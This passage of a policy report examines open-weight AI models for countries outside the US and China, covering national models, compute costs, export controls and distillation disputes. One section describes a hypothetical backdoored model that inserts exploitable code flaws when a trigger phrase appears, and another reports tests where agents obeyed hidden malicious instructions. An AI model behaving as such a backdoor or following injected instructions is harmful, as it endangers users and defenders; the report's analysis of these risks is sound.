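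The second premise is the strongest, at least for government projects. The first is less certain. It seems right for translation or tax advice, where a model only has to be good enough, but in cyber security a defender may need a model as good as the attacker's. The paper came out two months before Mythos Preview made that problem obvious. The French council, writing after the suspension, thinks it would be risky for Europe to leave model development to others and wants public computing power set aside for frontier research.

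Tools built on open foundations may not last either. The British government built an AI tool called Redbox for analysing complicated documents, but found that most officials just wanted secure access to a chatbot. It retired Redbox as commercial products improved. The Institute presents this as a lesson in good product management, but it is also evidence that public software can become obsolete almost as quickly as a national model.

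### Ukraine's national model

Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the base for its national model, Siaivo. Oleksandr Bornyakov, then the country's acting digital minister, explained the choice in his foreword to the Institute's paper: "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". According to Digital State's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*, Kyivstar, the country's largest telecom operator, pays for the model, leads the technical work and will hand the finished model to the state.

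Ukraine avoided the cost of training a model from scratch by starting from Gemma, but the project is still about a year late. The ministry and Kyivstar planned a first version by December 2025 when they signed their agreement that June. They then moved public testing to the end of spring 2026 and missed that date too. Ekonomichna Pravda's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* (2026) explains that the team first had to prepare its data and practise every step on a 4-billion-parameter model, because mistakes on a larger one would be expensive. The ministry now plans a test version by the end of December and public access in January 2027, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво"*.

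Most of the remaining difficulty lies in the data. InternetUA reports in *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) that about 90 institutions are contributing, and that the state archives alone have supplied more than 10 terabytes, some of which exists only on paper. It also reports that in November the project was still looking for volunteers to compare machine-read text with scans of the original documents. No foreign developer is likely to do this work for Ukraine. The ministry plans to publish the data, so it should stay useful even if Siaivo disappoints.

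Ukrainians had an open model in their language before Siaivo. The Bulgarian institute INSAIT adapted Gemma 3 to Ukrainian, in coordination with Ukraine's ministry, and released versions small enough to run on a single graphics chip. INSAIT says they beat open models up to five times their size on Ukrainian tests. A small country can therefore benefit from open weights without adapting a model itself, if a friendly neighbour does so.

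Ukraine is well on the way to adapting these models for itself, but not yet to serving them without foreign help. It uses computing power from the Polish company Beyond.pl for some government models, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Artificial Intelligence in courts and Diia* (2026). In June, Kyivstar announced plans for domestic capacity, as Lo Nostro and Marchandon reported in *Ukraine plans domestic AI computing capacity with Kyivstar* (2026).

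### Apertus, a Swiss model built in the open

Switzerland trained a fully open national model, Apertus, from scratch, which the Tony Blair Institute advises against. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the model is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates that the model's first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched in September 2025. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype*, adds that it trails open-weight models of similar size, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. The Zurich agency Liip tested version 1.5 and found it better, but still hasn't used Apertus for clients because too much of what the model writes isn't supported by the documents it is given.

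Apertus has done better where languages and privacy matter. About 40% of its training data is in languages other than English, including Romansh and Swiss German dialects. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and the news site Bajour uses it to search years of local parliamentary debates. People have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but downloads are a poor measure of real use. The project's community lead knows of only about 70 outside deployments.

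AI Singapore adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages because it is among the few models whose training data researchers can inspect. In this case one third country supplied a base model to another, and neither needed an American or Chinese one. The Swiss project has also given its researchers experience of training a large model, and the Institute itself values that experience more than the model. The Institute's warning about obsolescence was right, but that doesn't mean the money was wasted.

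### Whether dependence only changes its address

According to the Tony Blair Institute, Chinese models recently accounted for 50% to 60% of new open-model adoption and American ones for 25% to 30%. A country that replaces closed American services with open models will therefore often end up with Chinese ones. ORF Middle East calls this a choice between "two kinds of dependencies". Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on companies to keep publishing weights, and wants Europe to have several providers of its own. Governments can also restrict supply, and China has already proposed new controls on AI exports.

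Relying on a publisher for new open weights is still less dangerous than relying on a closed model. Users of a closed model lose access within minutes when it goes offline. If a publisher stops releasing weights, users keep the models they have and lose only future improvements, which gives them months to find another supplier. They can also hold models from several countries at once, so no single government or company could cut off their whole supply.

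ORF Middle East warns that American agencies may start to scrutinise foreign businesses that rely on Chinese models, as they did with Huawei's telecom equipment. A country could then face pressure to abandon a model even though nobody can withdraw it. ORF Middle East therefore advises governments to plan how they would stop using any model before they adopt it, by keeping their data, tests and other software separate from the model. Ukraine already has some experience of this. Reports differ on whether Siaivo uses Gemma 3 or Gemma 4, but the archive documents can be used to train either.

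### Whether downloaded weights stay useful

A downloaded model falls behind as newer models improve. If open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, as Mozilla estimates, a country that downloaded the best open model and then received nothing new for a year would be 16.4 months behind. If the length of tasks closed models can handle kept doubling every 5.5 months, the rate Mozilla measured, they could by then handle tasks about eight times as long as the downloaded model could (2^(16.4/5.5)), up from 1.74 times at the start.

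Old weights are a reasonable fallback for ordinary public services but a poor one for cyber defence. Ticino's translations will be as good next year as they are now, even if a better model exists by then. But a bank using an old model to defend itself against attackers who have newer ones would be in real danger. Countries can improve an old model through further training, although they may struggle to keep pace with a leading developer.

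### Foreign values and hidden flaws

Developers decide what a model learns and which answers it favors, so an imported model may describe a border dispute or a war the way its developers' government would. Fine-tuning can correct many such answers, and the Tony Blair Institute considers this a benefit of national versions. But people have to notice a bias before they can correct it, and those who adapt a model will mostly test the subjects they already worry about.

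A deliberately hidden flaw would be harder to find. Someone could train a model to write secure code normally but insert a weakness that an attacker can use when a request contains a certain phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase would see only secure code, and later fine-tuning might not remove the behaviour. ORF Middle East points out that an MIT licence does not rule this out, because the training data and methods are still secret. The Institute agrees that people can audit ordinary software line by line, but not a model.

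Closed models can have the same flaws, and outsiders have even fewer ways to look for them. With open weights, a government can at least run unlimited tests, disconnect the model from the internet and check that an update hasn't replaced it without notice. Swiss-style full openness also lets researchers search the training data. But Leslie Teo of AI Singapore says that developers who publish everything are likely to leave some data out, which makes their models less capable. A ministry may sensibly use a weaker, fully open model for asylum files and a stronger, less transparent one for drafting press releases.

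### Equal access gives nobody a lead

Every country can download the same weights on the same day, so having them gives no country an advantage over the others. For many purposes this doesn't matter. A clinic that uses a model to diagnose patients faster is better off even if clinics abroad do the same. In export markets and in war, where one country's gain can be another's loss, equal access mostly keeps a country from falling behind others that have the same weights.

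The Tony Blair Institute replies that countries can lead in what they add. Britain is funding a collection of more than 500,000 measured structures showing how drug-like molecules bind to proteins, about 20 times as many as scientists had gathered in the previous 50 years. But the Institute advises governments against reserving most such data for domestic users, because wider use makes the data more valuable. It expects the home country to keep an edge through proximity and collaboration. A cluster of laboratories around a university could plausibly keep such an edge, but it would probably be too small to make a country a leading AI power. National advantage may depend more on closed data, such as health records that privacy law keeps in the country.

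### Misuse from releases a country did not choose

When Zhipu publishes a model's weights, criminals can use the model against hospitals in Kenya or Portugal, whose governments had no part in the decision to release it. Ukraine is building public services on Google's open weights, but malware linked to Russian military hackers has used Alibaba's open weights against the Ukrainian government.

Third countries faced similar risks before modern AI. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, which used an attack tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) raises the concern that middle powers now face stronger attacks without access to the tools, data and contacts they need to prepare.

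Keeping models closed wouldn't necessarily protect countries that depend on foreign AI, because it can delay their defenders more than their attackers. In a country still outside Project Glasswing in August, security staff first got a tool comparable to Mythos when GLM-5.3 was released, on the same day that attackers got it. Countries inside the programme had less to gain from that release, because some of their defenders already had Mythos. Countries outside it still benefited somewhat from the restricted release of Mythos, because a fix that Mozilla makes with the model protects Firefox users everywhere.

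Chatham House considers two strategies. A country can align itself with Washington or Beijing in return for access, or middle powers can share warnings, train joint response teams and negotiate with developers as a group. It prefers cooperation, and warned on 3 June that alignment would not guarantee access in a crisis. Nine days later Britain and Japan lost access to Fable 5, along with everyone else. Cooperation could help middle powers' hospitals and companies patch flaws before attackers exploit them, though it would not give these countries a veto over the next release.

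## How chips, skills and money limit what third countries can do with open weights

A model with one trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. To run at a useful speed, it has to fit in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of this memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, just enough to hold the model with 128 gigabytes left over.

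The server needs the leftover memory to store intermediate results for every token in every current conversation. GLM-5.2 has 743 billion parameters, which leaves about 385 gigabytes free on eight H200s. But for conversations near the model's limit of a million tokens, the guide from vLLM, a free program for running models, recommends eight B200s, with 180 gigabytes each. The model uses only 39 billion parameters to produce any one token, which saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because the next token may need different ones.

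Kimi K3 is bigger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to its model card. Moonshot stores most of them in half a byte each, but they fill about 1,560 gigabytes, which is too much for one H200 server. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300s can hold them, and Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports running Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of the same size, on eight B300s. Moonshot advises using 64 or more accelerators, probably because a larger group serves many users more efficiently.

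AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), so an eight-chip server costs hundreds of thousands. Most governments and large hospitals could afford one. But supporters of open release often also expect it to make many more countries competitive in AI, and a country's competitiveness depends on how many copies of a model it can run at once.

### From one copy to a million agents

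Suppose a ministry has 2,000 staff who each send 20 requests to GLM-5.2 in an eight-hour day. Each request contains 5,000 tokens and each answer 1,000. The model can write a little over 70 tokens a second when it handles one request on eight of Nvidia's H20 chips. If it writes half as fast when busy, an answer takes about 29 seconds. About 1.4 new requests arrive every second, so about 40 are in progress at any moment. The vLLM guide suggests starting with a limit of 32 simultaneous requests on a server with newer chips, so the ministry would need two servers.

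The same method gives rough figures for larger uses. The national service below has 10 million users who each make ten such requests a day, with peaks at twice the average, and the agents work around the clock. The cost figures are based on $10 per chip per hour, the price that *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses for Nvidia's GB200. Older chips are cheaper. The power figures are based on 2 kilowatts per chip, as at OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas.

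| Use | Requests in progress | Chips | Power | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | 40 | 16 | 32 kilowatts | $1.4 million |
| National service | 66,000 at peak | 16,500 | 33 megawatts | $1.4 billion |
| One million agents | 1 million | 250,000 | 500 megawatts | $22 billion |

The last row depends heavily on how much text each agent must keep in working memory. A server with eight of AMD's MI350X chips running GLM-5.2 has working memory for about 2.2 million tokens. If 32 agents share it, each has room for 69,000 tokens, roughly a short book. An agent working on a big program might need half a million. Only four such agents would fit on a server, so a million of them would need two million chips and 4 gigawatts of power, as much as four typical nuclear plants produce.

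Hosted models are often cheaper for small users. According to Thunder Compute, a cloud company, Kimi K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, the ministry would pay 3 cents per request, for a total of about $300,000 over 250 working days. That is less than a quarter of the cost of its own servers, which would sit idle at night. But the ministry would have to send its text to someone else's machines. The national service would cost about $1.1 billion a year at the same prices, close to the estimate in the table.

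Open weights let almost any government run a model for its own staff, and a reasonably rich government can serve its whole population. Very few governments could pay to run a million agents.

### What third countries have and are building

The world's AI chips were equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If those shares apply to the whole stock, the rest of the world has about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. That share may be shrinking, since the United States took 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026).

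Many third countries plan to build much more. The gigawatt figures below add up the large projects listed in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects where AI computing will be. The French entry comes from the newsletter Silicon Continent's *Should everyone get an AI industry?*, and the counts of computing hubs come from ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. Most of the rest comes from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, including the estimated time between a project's approval and when it starts operating.

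| Country | Large projects announced or under way | Progress and obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | About 22 months to first operation, before any delay from war |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW | Shares the region's war risk |
| India | 5 GW | At least five AI computing hubs in 2025 |
| South Korea | 4 GW | No major cluster publicly known to be operating; about 40 months |
| France | One site for 1.1 million H100s, and four smaller ones | Government has identified sites that are ready to build on |
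| United Kingdom | – | About 34 months; 5–7 years for a grid connection |
| Japan | Sites of several hundred megawatts | At least four hubs in 2025; over 5 years for a grid connection around Tokyo |

Announced plans are a poor guide to how much computing capacity a country will have. At about $50 billion per gigawatt, an estimate cited by the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, the Emirati plans would cost $250 billion. India's proposed national AI fund of about $5 billion a year would pay for only a tenth of a gigawatt annually, so private and foreign companies would have to build most of the 5 gigawatts planned in India. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the gigawatt-scale projects in France and Australia to match, at best, what industry leaders built years earlier.

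The Gulf plans also depend on peace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared the value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and ranked the Emirates first. The Emirates fell to sixth in their scenario for a prolonged war with Iran, which included a year's delay, higher building costs and expensive insurance. Alexander (2026) is more optimistic in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*.

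Having a data centre on its territory doesn't give a government control of the chips inside. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between what a country's companies do and what happens on its soil. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnam hosts four, while Vietnamese companies hold one. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of what they build abroad will serve their own customers. A host government can still tax the operator, inspect the site or require a share of the capacity as a condition of approval. Open weights make such a share more useful, because the government can choose which model to run on it.

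### Export controls and scarce memory

The US government can't stop a foreign ministry from downloading weights that are already public, but it can refuse to license the export of chips to run them. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, argues that chip production can't keep up with demand, which gives the United States more leverage over who gets chips and more reason to use it. It also warns that rising prices could shut out American researchers. The same prices would shut out a university in a poorer country sooner.

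Controls aimed at China can also affect third countries. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If Washington responds with stricter checks on Malaysian buyers, honest buyers will also wait longer.

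Memory is a particular problem for users of large open models. GLM-5.2, for example, has to keep all 743 billion parameters in memory even though it uses only 39 billion at a time, so a buyer may need more chips to hold the model than to run its calculations. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips and mounting them beside the processor. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains how to calculate the amount of this memory, packaging and processor wafers that a given number of AI chips requires. A shortage of any of the three limits chip output. South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which could give South Korea some bargaining power even though it has no major AI cluster publicly known to be operating.

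A country restricted to older chips may also run the same weights more slowly. Thunder Compute notes that H100s and H200s can load Kimi K3 but have to convert its compressed weights while running it, whereas Nvidia's B200 and B300 and AMD's MI350X use them directly.

A country waiting for a data centre falls further behind as others keep buying chips. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued, quarterly sales would grow about fivefold in the 22 months it takes to get a data centre running in the Emirates, and about 25-fold in the 42 months it takes in Germany.

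### If the released model can do research

At present, staff time limits how much computing power most institutions can use. The ministry's 2,000 staff can read only so many answers, so a third server would add little. An AGI that planned, carried out and checked research by itself would remove much of that limit. A state could then get more work done by running more copies, so its output would depend on its supply of chips.

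If each H100-equivalent could run four copies of a released AGI, a small country with 36,000 of them, 1% of what all third countries have together, would gain the equivalent of 144,000 researchers. That is more than most countries employ now. The United States, with about 14.4 million H100-equivalents, could run nearly 58 million copies. Publishing the weights would make the small country far more capable than it was, but it would have only one copy for every 400 in the United States.

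The difference in results could be much smaller than 400 to 1. Copies may duplicate one another's work, and experiments in medicine or materials need laboratories and time. If research output grew with the square root of the number of copies, the ratio would be 20 to 1. The small country could also use discoveries that others published. But research into AI itself needs chips to run experiments as well as the AI researchers themselves, and a country that got ahead could use its wealth to buy more chips. Nobody knows which effects would be stronger.

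An AGI release would probably also make chips more expensive. If one copy of the model does work worth $50 an hour, a chip running four copies produces $200 of work an hour, and its owner has little reason to rent it out for $10. The rent should rise towards $200 until manufacturers make more chips or abundant AI labour lowers the price of the work. Because the model would be free, much of the gain from releasing it would go to whoever already owned chips.

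### Cheaper tasks, smaller models and rented chips

One argument that computing power will matter less is that the requirements are falling quickly. *GLM 5.2 W4AFP8* (2026) describes a version of GLM-5.2 that stores most weights in half a byte each, which cuts their total size from 755 to 368 gigabytes. The developers measured no loss of quality. This version can handle a million-token conversation on a single server, while the original can handle only about half a million tokens on the same server.

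Smaller models reduce the requirements further. GLM-5.3-Flash, which turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack for about $20, needs about 330 gigabytes for its weights. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash* says the model also runs on one server with eight Huawei Ascend chips, so a country that couldn't get American chips might still be able to use it. Among the smallest models, GMI Cloud lists a 24-billion-parameter programming model that fits on one 32-gigabyte graphics card and a Microsoft model small enough to run on an ordinary processor.

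The cost of a given task has also fallen fast. The ITU, a United Nations agency, reports that graphics chips' performance per dollar doubles about every two years, and that the computing power needed for a given level of image recognition halves every nine months. If both rates applied to language models, the cost of a given task would fall about 3.6-fold a year, and the $1.1 billion national service would cost about $24 million after three years. Language models may not follow the trend for image recognition, but even a much slower decline would make translation or tax advice affordable for poor countries.

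Falling costs help much less with competition, because a rival's costs fall at the same rate. A country with 400 times as many chips can still do 400 times as much. Small models also tend to do worse than large ones on difficult work, and in research or war a small difference in ability may matter a great deal.

Renting gives a country access to chips without years of construction. Open weights make renting safer because a customer that loses one host can move the model to another, which isn't possible with most closed models. But many hosts buy the same American chips or rent from the same few companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that a provider might redirect scarce capacity or cut off foreign customers in a crisis, when demand would be greatest. Rented chips work well for everyday public services but are risky for an army or for a country that wants to compete in AGI research.

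### Energy, engineers and data

Cheap electricity gives a country only a limited advantage in selling computing services. In a World Bank paper, *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) modelled the sale of these services across 85 countries. Production costs differed by only 12% to 20%, because chips make up most of the cost and sell at similar prices everywhere. A buyer worried about unstable rules or poor data protection could easily forgo a saving of that size. Lokshin concludes that weak institutional credibility holds developing countries back more than the price of power does.

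Getting connected to the grid is harder than paying for the electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $543 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. New data centres can wait up to ten years for a connection in the Netherlands and up to seven in Germany. Some developers burn gas on site in the meantime, but GE Vernova, a large maker of gas turbines, has sold out through 2028. The ministry's two servers draw only 32 kilowatts, so none of this would stop it.

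Running a large model well takes skill. CAISI reproduced some of Zhipu's published GLM-5.2 results to check that it had set the model up correctly. The model's scores on mathematics tests were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Zhipu had supplied. A hospital that left out that prompt might conclude that the model was worse than advertised. The Tony Blair Institute attributes much of the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to the tools and tests around the model, which don't come with downloaded weights.

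Changing a model takes more hardware than running one. Ordinary full fine-tuning stores each weight along with the information needed to adjust it, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter. A trillion-parameter model then needs about 16,000 gigabytes, or 15 H200 servers instead of the one needed to run it. Engineers can avoid most of this extra hardware by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, but a large change in ability may need the full method. Engineers also need suitable data and practice, as Ukraine found with Siaivo.

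Some smaller countries are well placed to find AI researchers and developers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head, and the number moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. The United States still has more of them than any other country. Countries that want to attract some of them will need to offer chips to work with as well as good salaries.

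### Which states would gain most and least

Rich countries with good engineers and modest ambitions probably gain the most from today's open models. With a few thousand chips, Switzerland or Singapore can adapt an open model, run it for every public office and keep sensitive data within the country.

Open release of an AGI would particularly benefit countries that have chips, electricity and money but no frontier model of their own. The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case because the weights are the main thing it lacks, although it would still need American export licences and stability in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia and France could benefit similarly if they complete the projects they have announced.

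Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea have the money and engineers to use an AGI but would be short of data centres to run it. They could reduce the shortage by approving data centres and connecting them to the grid faster. India could also benefit from faster construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that building a year faster would lift it from fifth to second in their ranking. With 1.4 billion people, it would still have little computing power per person.

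The ITU counted more than 150 countries without an AI computing hub, and these would gain the least competitively. Their clinics and schools would still benefit from small models and cheap hosted ones. But countries that depend on call centres or outsourced programming could end up worse off, because their foreign customers could use AI agents instead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that if income shifts from workers to AI companies, a country that hosts none of that business could lose tax revenue with nothing to replace it. A closed AGI could do the same damage, but an open one would let many more companies compete for the work from the first day.

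## Open models in the rivalry between the United States and China

American companies have the best closed models and most of the world's AI chips, but Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. These facts are connected because a developer with few chips and limited access to foreign customers has more to gain from letting other people run its models.

### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

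Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it probably contains. They put its working capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye looked for larger Chinese sites and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. They expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

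Huawei cannot quickly close the gap with Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is weaker. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts its total output of computing power at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. High-bandwidth memory currently limits Huawei's output most. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

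The chip shortage limits Chinese developers when they serve customers as well as when they train models. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, quotes Zhipu as saying it was "pushing every chip to its limit just to serve inference". If such a company publishes its weights, hosting companies abroad can run the model on their own chips. The developer loses some revenue but gains users it could not have served.

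A shortage of chips only partly explains why Chinese companies release their models openly, since a company with too few chips could instead keep its model closed and raise the price. Foreign customers' distrust probably matters too. Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services, so a foreign bank has good reason to run a model itself instead of sending its records to a server in China.

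State policy also favours openness. The government's AI Plus initiative, now part of the 15th Five-Year Plan, aims to spread AI through the whole economy, and free weights help with that. Remler reports that more than 20 large state-owned industrial companies began adopting DeepSeek's R1 within weeks of its release. The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 also treat open-source technology leniently. These policies encourage developers to release their models openly but do not require it. In Remler's view, the Communist Party can let models spread because it controls what goes into them. Developers must register public products, pass a security assessment and make their models reflect "socialist core values".

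### How widely people use Chinese models

According to Remler, the three most-used models in early 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, were all Chinese, and some cost as little as a seventeenth of the price of American ones. Mozilla's August ranking and the Tony Blair Institute's estimate that Chinese models make up at least half of new open-model adoption also suggest that Chinese models are widely used.

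None of these figures measures China's share of all AI use. OpenRouter is popular with start-ups, which can easily switch to a cheaper model, and its data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and anyone who runs a downloaded copy. Some people also use Chinese models without knowing it. The American programming tools Cursor and Windsurf included models from Zhipu. Users discovered this when Chinese characters appeared in their code.

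Large organisations abroad have also adopted Chinese models. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has built DeepSeek into its operations. But Chinese AI chips are not yet spreading abroad with the models. Huawei paused overseas sales of its AI chips in September because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Foreign users of Chinese models will therefore mostly keep running them on American hardware.

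### The American argument for keeping weights private

American opponents of open release often start from chip controls. They reason as follows:

1. Chip controls hold China back by making large training runs difficult.
2. A published American model gives Chinese developers the result of such a run without the chips.
3. That model is better than what they would otherwise have.

The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration warned in *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of its 2024 report on open weights, that rival countries could use American weights to get around controls on computing power, learn how the models work and spend the savings on other things. At the time, Chinese developers were building on the architecture of Meta's Llama 2.

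The evidence for the first premise is good, given how far behind Horinger is. The second is only partly true, because running the published model also takes chips, and according to Epoch AI's figures, China has about a seventh as many as the United States.

The third premise has changed most since 2024. Publishing an ordinary American open model now gives Chinese developers little, because their own are at least as good. Publishing the best closed model would still help them. If Anthropic had published Claude Fable 5.1's weights at launch, they would have gained about two months by Raschka's measure of general ability. The gain would have been larger in cyber skills, where the lag is about five months. They could also have built on the better model in the meantime.

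### The American argument for publishing

Supporters of American open models worry more about who supplies the rest of the world. Their reasoning is:

1. Many people abroad will use an open model whatever American companies do.
2. If there is no good American one, they will use a Chinese one.
3. Widespread use of Chinese models gives China lasting influence.

NTIA also made this case in the same 2024 report. It expected American open models to help the United States set norms for AI and to reduce developing countries' need for a rival's models. The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encouraged American companies to release open models because they could become global standards in business and research. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls and for studies of the risks of Chinese models. *Model Panic*, from the free-market think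 tank R Street Institute, argues that the United States is now ceding ground to China because of Washington's fear of open-source AI.

The adoption figures support the first two premises, and so do the foreign reactions to the suspension of Anthropic's best models in June 2026.

The third premise is harder to assess. The clearest evidence comes from the models' answers to political questions. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and measured how many official talking points the answers contained. In Chinese, the first DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3% and a version released four months later scored 25.7%, while American models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own computers, so the bias was in the weights. This could gradually influence what people abroad believe, but most business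 users ask about non-political subjects such as invoices and code.

Remler also worries about security. In CAISI's tests, agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed. But GLM-5.2 resisted every such attack that CAISI tried in 2026, so this weakness is not common to all Chinese models. A foreign government can also replace a Chinese model it dislikes, though Remler thinks lock-in would make this slow and expensive.

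Even if all three premises are true, they do not show that American companies should publish their best models. To compete for foreign users, an American open model has to be about as good as the best Chinese open one. A model at that level would help Chinese developers very little, so the United States could act on both arguments at once. Meta, Amazon and the start-up Reflection AI are trying to build such a model. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Reflection AI released Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, in October. But at its release, Amazon's Ergo was still well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

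Remler prefers to measure what Chinese models can do rather than how far they trail American ones. A Chinese model that can attack a power grid is dangerous even if an American model is better at it. On this view, a wider American lead offers little reassurance, and neither publishing nor withholding American weights affects the Chinese models already in circulation.

### The dispute between Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei

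In June 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's Dario Amodei said about AI. Huang argued that people who want AI to be safe should develop it in the open, and suggested that Amodei thought only Anthropic should build it. Amodei angrily denied having said so.

Huang and Amodei also disagree about selling chips to China. Huang wants Chinese developers to keep building on American hardware. Amodei considers chips the main American advantage, and in January 2026 he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

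The disagreement over chips is partly about open models, because Chinese developers would use additional chips to train models that anyone could download. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That would probably improve the best open models, which China's rivals could use too. Open models also lend some support to Huang's position, because if Chinese developers design their models for Nvidia's chips, people everywhere who download those models have a reason to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could lose that business if the developers design for Huawei's chips instead, although Huawei currently has few to sell abroad.

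Each man's company would profit from the policy he favors. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, Zhou reports, and Anthropic gains when Chinese competitors are short of chips.

### What American companies allege about distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. It is legal and common when a company uses its own models, but American companies object when competitors distill their models. In written testimony to Congress, Mahmood describes a February 2026 memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using sophisticated methods to copy its models. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

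The US government took up the complaint. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, issued a memorandum about "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies. The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reports. They also wrote that the Chinese government probably knew about it, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

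EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* lists larger figures that Anthropic published that month. Anthropic counted each company over a different period, so the daily averages below are easier to compare than the totals.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
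| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and without legal basis. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

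### How much distillation explains

The evidence that Chinese companies collected Claude's outputs is fairly strong, though most of it comes from Anthropic. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The traffic came through a network of fraudulent accounts, which an ordinary customer eager to try a new model probably wouldn't use.

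It is much less clear how much the outputs helped. Anthropic can count requests but cannot see how a competitor trains its models. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure, because a few well-chosen examples may help more than millions of repetitive ones. Kratsios acknowledged in his memo that the copies cannot do everything the originals can, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

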